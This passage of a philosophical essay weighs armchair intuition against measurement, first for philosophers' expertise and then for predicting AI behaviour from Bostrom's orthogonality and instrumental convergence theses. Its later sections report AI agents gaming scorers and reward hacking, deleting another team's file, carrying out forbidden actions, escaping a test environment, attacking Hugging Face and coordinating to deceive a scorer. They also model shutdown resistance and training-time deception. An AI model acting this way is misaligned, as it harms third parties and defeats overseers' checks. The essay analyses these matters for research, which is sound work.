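Philosophers like these would not normally base a theory on their answers. Rini uses John Rawls's term *considered judgements* for those they would use, which are confident, stable and attentive to the facts of the case. On her view, the results threaten the expertise defence only if they come from philosophers who wrongly believe their judgements are stable.

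The second study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman goes a long way towards showing that the order of the cases affects some philosophers' settled judgements. It made participants slow down, and order influenced philosophers who reported a stable opinion as much as it influenced the rest. But the delay was only 15 seconds, and the study did not ask the same philosophers about the same case twice. Rini recommends asking twice, recording how confident people are, and letting them answer that they have no settled view.

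She also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers might have the same unreliable first reactions as everyone else but be better at noticing which ones to discard, or at spotting bad inferences from the rest. Surveys that collect quick verdicts cannot test this possibility. The best evidence against it was the 2012 finding that order influences which principles philosophers endorse, but that finding did not replicate.

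There is some evidence that philosophers have skills of this kind. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Deanna Kuhn in which graduate students in philosophy were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. More recently, Schindler and Saint-Germier found that people with doctorates in philosophy were slightly better than laypeople at identifying which details of a thought experiment matter. Neither result shows that philosophy courses produced the skill, because people who enjoy arguments may be more likely to take such courses.

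*Philosophical expertise under the microscope* argues that the expertise defence partly succeeds once we distinguish the kinds of expertise philosophers have. Nado is less hopeful. In *Philosophical Expertise and Scientific Expertise*, she accepts that philosophers are probably experts in something, but not in intuition, and thinks that other kinds of expertise would not answer the experimental critics. If a philosopher's initial verdict depends on how the case is worded, reasoning well from it will not make it true. Philosophical skill helps with this problem only if it leads the philosopher to question the verdict itself.

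To test whether philosophical training makes judgements more reliable, researchers could give philosophers and equally educated people from other fields a case in one of two wordings, chosen at random, and record their first verdicts. Each person would then have a week to write a short defence of a conclusion, exchange criticisms with someone who had read the same wording, and revise. The researchers would measure how far the final conclusions still depended on the wording, which they could do without knowing which conclusion is correct. They could also plant an invalid argument in the material and count how many people found it.

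Some studies have already used parts of this design. Stępińska (2024), in *Argumenty czy intuicja* ("Arguments or intuition"), examined the conscious reasoning behind people's judgements of Gettier cases, and how those judgements might shift, instead of only counting answers. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which compares the moral competence of AI systems with that of people, gave professional philosophers twelve newly written moral stories, with language that might suggest an answer removed. But it used responses from only nine philosophers, far too few to measure a bias. New stories may not remove the problem of familiarity, because, as Rini points out, a new case is relevant only if it depends on the same distinctions as the old ones, and philosophers are likely to notice that it does.

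If the wording influenced philosophers' final conclusions much less than their first verdicts, but influenced other people's conclusions nearly as much as before, this would be good evidence that philosophers handle unreliable verdicts better. If the influence shrank equally in both groups, the improvement would be due to time and discussion, which anyone can use. To find out whether studying philosophy gave philosophers an advantage, researchers would have to test students before and after their training, as the Warsaw team did.

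## What standing is left for arguments about artificial agents not yet built

Philosophers also use armchair methods to predict how machines that nobody has built would behave. In the best-known example, Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues for two theses. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, serve so many goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Together the theses suggest that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might harm people who got in its way.

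### The steps behind the two theses

Bostrom's case combines four kinds of step, and different evidence counts against each.

| Kind of step | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends | It leaves out something that makes intelligent systems powerful |
| Claim of possibility | A superintelligent agent could want only to count sand | A hidden contradiction, or a law of nature that rules it out |
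| Judgement of what an agent would do | An agent with a goal for the future would try to stay in existence | Capable agents with such goals that do not try |
| Assumption about what people will build | An AI with a simple goal is easier to build than one with human values | Experience of building AI systems |

In one sentence near the end of his paper, Bostrom makes both a claim about what could exist and a guess about engineering. He writes that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is no less possible than one that values human welfare, and "probably technically easier" to build.

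Bostrom gives reasons for his claims about what a strange agent would do, and rarely asks readers simply to see that they are true. Cappelen and Deutsch's account of how philosophers work therefore fits his paper better than it fits Gettier's. A critic can examine his premises without surveying anyone's reactions.

Quine, BonJour, Machery and Williamson developed their views with other examples in mind, so applying those views to artificial agents requires inferences that they might not all accept.

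### Possible goals and probable ones

Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence so that it doesn't require sensible goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner and so count as intelligent under this definition.

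Given that definition, a rationalist can defend the orthogonality thesis by reflecting on what it is to plan well and what it is to want to count sand, and finding no conflict between them. But there may be a conflict she has missed, just as someone who knew no astronomy would see no conflict in supposing that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. Bostrom's remark that one can "easily conceive" of a sand-counting machine is therefore weak support for the thesis by itself.

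In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis by describing agents that would make it true. One of them is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The definition doesn't specify what is rewarded, so AIXI could be given almost any goal. Nobody could run AIXI on a real computer, but Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could have essentially arbitrary goals too.

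None of this makes a sand-counting machine likely. Most arrangements of a thousand bricks are not walls, but bricklayers usually build walls because they do not arrange bricks at random. Likewise, the range of possible goals does not show which goals developers will give their systems, deliberately or by accident. Even on BonJour's view that some links between evidence and probability are a priori, we would need evidence to judge which goals are likely.

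*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then reasoning as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) similarly stresses that Bostrom supposes only that programmers *could* give a superintelligence stable, overriding goals. The criticism applies more to some of Bostrom's readers than to his paper, where he says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to instil.

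Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build bears on which goals artificial agents are likely to have, but it is the part of his argument that has dated most. In 2012 it was natural to picture programmers writing a goal into a machine's code. Developers now train leading systems on huge amounts of human writing, then adjust the systems' behaviour with further training. Bostrom had allowed that a machine might inherit human motives if engineers copied a human brain. Training on human writing is a looser kind of inheritance, which he does not discuss in his paper. It may make humanlike values easier to produce than he expected, or produce only a good imitation of them.

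A Quinean would regard such a revision as normal. She would treat both theses as parts of a theory about intelligent systems and keep them as long as they helped her predict what such systems do. She would also be willing to change the definition of intelligence. The main published dispute about the first thesis begins with that definition.

### Whether "intelligence" keeps one meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows:

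1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In line 1 it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but much more of it. In line 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow.

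Müller and Cannon also argue that neither meaning of "intelligence" makes both lines plausible. Line 2 is doubtful if it concerns general intelligence, because people sometimes reflect on their goals and give them up, and a machine that greatly exceeded human thinking in nearly every area could presumably do so too. Line 1 is doubtful if it concerns only instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they pose no threat because they deal only with the board. To be dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things beyond the game, such as its electricity supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this would not also reconsider its goal.

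They use an imaginary program, AlphaGo+++, to illustrate the problem. On the usual view, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

A defender of Bostrom can explain the difference. The first thought helps the program win, so a good planner has a use for it. The program might also understand the second, but acting on it would require some standard of importance other than winning. Müller and Cannon's example of a person who widens her view is an adult who lets a small child beat her at chess. She does so because she already cares about the child's enjoyment as well as about winning. If people usually revise one goal in light of others, a machine with only one goal might have no basis for revising it.

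Müller and Cannon consider the reply that a machine might realise it ought to behave differently and not be moved to do so. They think this assumption needs a defence, and ask whether a machine without moral motivation would have any motivation at all. Bostrom had already argued that his thesis could survive even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because an agent might plan superbly without being able to grasp them. He may be right, but a machine that could manipulate people would need a detailed understanding of their moral beliefs, and neither paper shows how much of that understanding it could have without coming to care about anything moral.

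Choosing a definition will not answer this question. If Bostrom stipulates that intelligence is only planning skill, he makes line 2 easier to defend, but he still has to show that systems with that skill could become dangerous without also starting to revise their goals. Müller and Cannon support their view mainly by pointing out that humans reflect on their goals and act on the results. That is evidence about one kind of mind, which evolved in groups and has many competing desires. Their conclusion is also limited, since they accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

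### From a useful means to a likely action

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom says that certain means would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for many goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.

A simple model shows what reflection can contribute here. Suppose that an agent always takes whichever option gives it the best chance of reaching its goal. Let p be its chance if it keeps running undisturbed, and q its chance if someone switches it off. Let c be the amount by which resisting would lower its chance, perhaps because people would fight back. The agent will resist exactly when

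p − c > q.

With the invented figures p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and c = 0.2, resisting shutdown gives the agent a 70% chance of success and accepting it gives 10%, so the agent resists. But if copies of the agent would carry on its work, q might be 0.85, and then it would let people switch it off. Bostrom similarly says that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

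The inequality follows from the description of the agent, so anyone can derive it from the armchair. But reflection does not establish the values of p, q and c, or that a given machine always takes the option with the best chance, which is a strong assumption about how the machine works.

Bostrom's paper qualifies its thesis in many ways. An agent might change its final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it has 32, but only if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do. The most dramatic predictions, including the colonisation of space, concern an agent with no serious rivals, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how rivals would change these predictions. The thesis is therefore strongest for an agent without serious rivals, and such an agent may never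 exist.

Later writers have examined the inference with formal methods. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, as Bostrom expected, and also to leave less to chance and keep more choices open. He found no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argues that the leading attempts to prove mathematically that artificial agents would seek power face serious difficulties.

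Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. Often nobody can say which of two options would give an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This agrees with Bostrom's emphasis on an agent without rivals, but it makes the prediction depend heavily on how much power people let such systems acquire.

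These disputes are about what follows from a model, and nobody in them relies on a gut reaction to a story. The experimental critics' findings about order and wording therefore barely weaken this part of the argument.

### Imagining minds unlike ours

The critics' findings matter more when someone skips the model and tries to imagine what an alien mind would do or feel. Machery thinks people judge badly when a case is unfamiliar and separates features that normally go together. The case of a superintelligent sand-counter is unfamiliar, and it separates great intelligence from boredom, curiosity and concern for anyone.

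Bostrom begins his paper with a similar warning. He thinks the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have vastly different personalities only because people compare them with other human minds. Among all possible minds, the two would be very similar. He uses the point against those who expect a clever machine to share human motives. It is equally a reason to distrust a reader who finds it *obvious* that such a machine would be ruthless, since she may be imagining a ruthless person.

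Williamson's account of imagination explains how the mistake could happen. People learn to predict others by living among humans and animals, and other people's behaviour often corrects their mistakes. Someone who asks herself what she would do if she wanted only to count sand may imagine getting bored after an hour. Nothing in the description of the machine supports that, and she has never met such a machine whose behaviour could correct her. She would do better to reason instead from a simplified model like the one above, as Williamson now recommends for much of philosophy. She would then need some way to check whether real machines resemble the model.

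A 2023 study by Justin Sytsma and Melissa Snater, which Knobe describes, directly tested how people judge one kind of artificial mind. Participants imagined that scientists scan a person's body and brain in molecular detail, then build an android that looks exactly like her and is controlled by a perfect computer simulation of her working brain. They rated their agreement that the android would feel pain when injured, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Many strongly agreed, and many others strongly disagreed.

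If the question has one right answer, a large share of the participants got it wrong. Knobe would add that many probably felt drawn to both answers. So a philosopher who finds it obvious that the android would, or would not, feel pain should not treat her reaction as strong evidence. The android is about as close to a human being as an artificial mind could be. We have even less experience to draw on when we judge what a machine with a very different design would feel.

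A survey that asked whether the android was "conscious" might also collect answers to a different question from the one philosophers had in mind. In *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, Sytsma and Snater (2021) suggest that people mostly use "consciousness" for being awake, being aware or exercising control, while many philosophers use it for what an experience feels like.

The android study does little to weaken Bostrom's two theses, because they concern how agents behave. A machine could resist people who tried to switch it off whether or not it felt anything. The study does more to weaken armchair claims about whether such machines could suffer.

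### What the cheating figures add

One expectation about artificial agents was first supported by argument and is now studied by measurement. If an agent tries to get the highest score on a task, and can get it without doing what the people who set the task wanted, it has no reason to do what they wanted, so it will meet the task's literal terms and ignore the intent. Like the inequality about switching off, this follows from a description of the agent and doesn't show how often real systems behave this way.

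Programmers had also met the problem in practice. OpenAI's 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

Researchers now call this *reward hacking*, and the security company Gray Swan measures it in current systems. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) gives the highest figure as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

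The individual figures are not very precise. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that cheated in one run out of five on a single scenario, and in no others, would score 0.8%. But a margin of that size could not explain the difference between the top and bottom of the list.

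Gray Swan's idea of cheating matches the armchair expectation only in part. According to Faisal, it covers three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. The second is the closest match. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This freed the space as instructed, but not in the way anyone intended. An agent that crosses a boundary, however, may be breaking its instructions outright, in which case it has not satisfied even the letter of the task.

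Other researchers use different definitions. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which is almost exactly what the argument predicts. The British government's AI Security Institute instead counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in a hacking exercise and then carried them out. The armchair expectation that an agent would exploit gaps in its instructions was too narrow here, because some agents also ignore clear instructions.

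The measurements establish the claim of possibility, since whatever happens is possible. They also establish how often it happens and in which systems. Reflection alone could not have done this, because the argument was compatible with a rate of 0.8% or of 62.8%.

The differences between models also count against the simplest version of the argument. If cheating came from intelligence together with a desire for a high score, one would expect more capable models to cheat at least as often as weaker ones. Yet Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. As with the astronomer's triangle, the prediction depended on several assumptions, and the result does not show which one failed. The newer model may have gained other aims besides a high score through better training, may plan less single-mindedly than the argument requires, or may be better at recognising a test and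 behaving well during it. A Quinean would expect researchers to test these explanations separately before rejecting the theory or concluding that it survives.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, run with six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no earlier submissions from teammates to look at, 33% cheated. Among those who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no submissions to copy, where 70% of agents who had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of the others.

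Bostrom's theses describe an agent by its intelligence and its final goal. Vaid's agents came from the same few models, yet their behaviour changed greatly with what they had just seen. Examples of successful cheats may have influenced them by showing what would get their work accepted, which a good planner would want to know. This explains less well why so many agents copied cheats labelled "rejected". A theory of what such agents would do therefore needs to include how they respond to other agents, and no one could have worked out the size of that response by reflection.

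An incident in July 2026 looks more like instrumental convergence. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They sought information and access that nobody had given them, apparently as a means to a high score. But the test was of hacking, so breaking into computers was close to the task itself, and the incident is weaker evidence about what an agent would do if its goal had nothing to do with security.

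### When present systems are a poor guide

Measurement is also limited, because researchers can test only the systems they have. In the essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that larger systems often acquire abilities that nobody designed and that smaller ones lacked. Extrapolating from present trends will therefore miss some important changes. To help predict future systems, he recommended adding thought experiments about ideal optimisers to comparisons with present systems and with humans.

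One of his examples is a system that has its own aims and understands that it is being trained. It behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change it, and stops once training is over. This is Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to protect its present goals, applied to machine learning. A rationalist can accept it as a claim about what is possible and what would follow if a system met the description, but the claim doesn't establish how likely it is that any system does.

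The example is still useful because it gives a reason to doubt a particular kind of measurement. A low rate of cheating on a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere, and someone who had never considered Steinhardt's system might not think to check this. Researchers can check by giving a model the same tasks in settings that look like tests and in settings that look like ordinary work, then comparing how often it cheats. Equal rates would be some evidence against the worry, although a sufficiently capable system might recognize both settings as tests.

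Thought experiments of this kind need only describe a possibility clearly enough for someone to look for it, so they do not depend on reliable verdicts about strange minds. Steinhardt also uses them to judge what future systems will probably be like, which requires the ideal optimiser to resemble the systems people actually build. Today's figures, which range from under 1% to over 60%, suggest that some systems resemble it much more than others.
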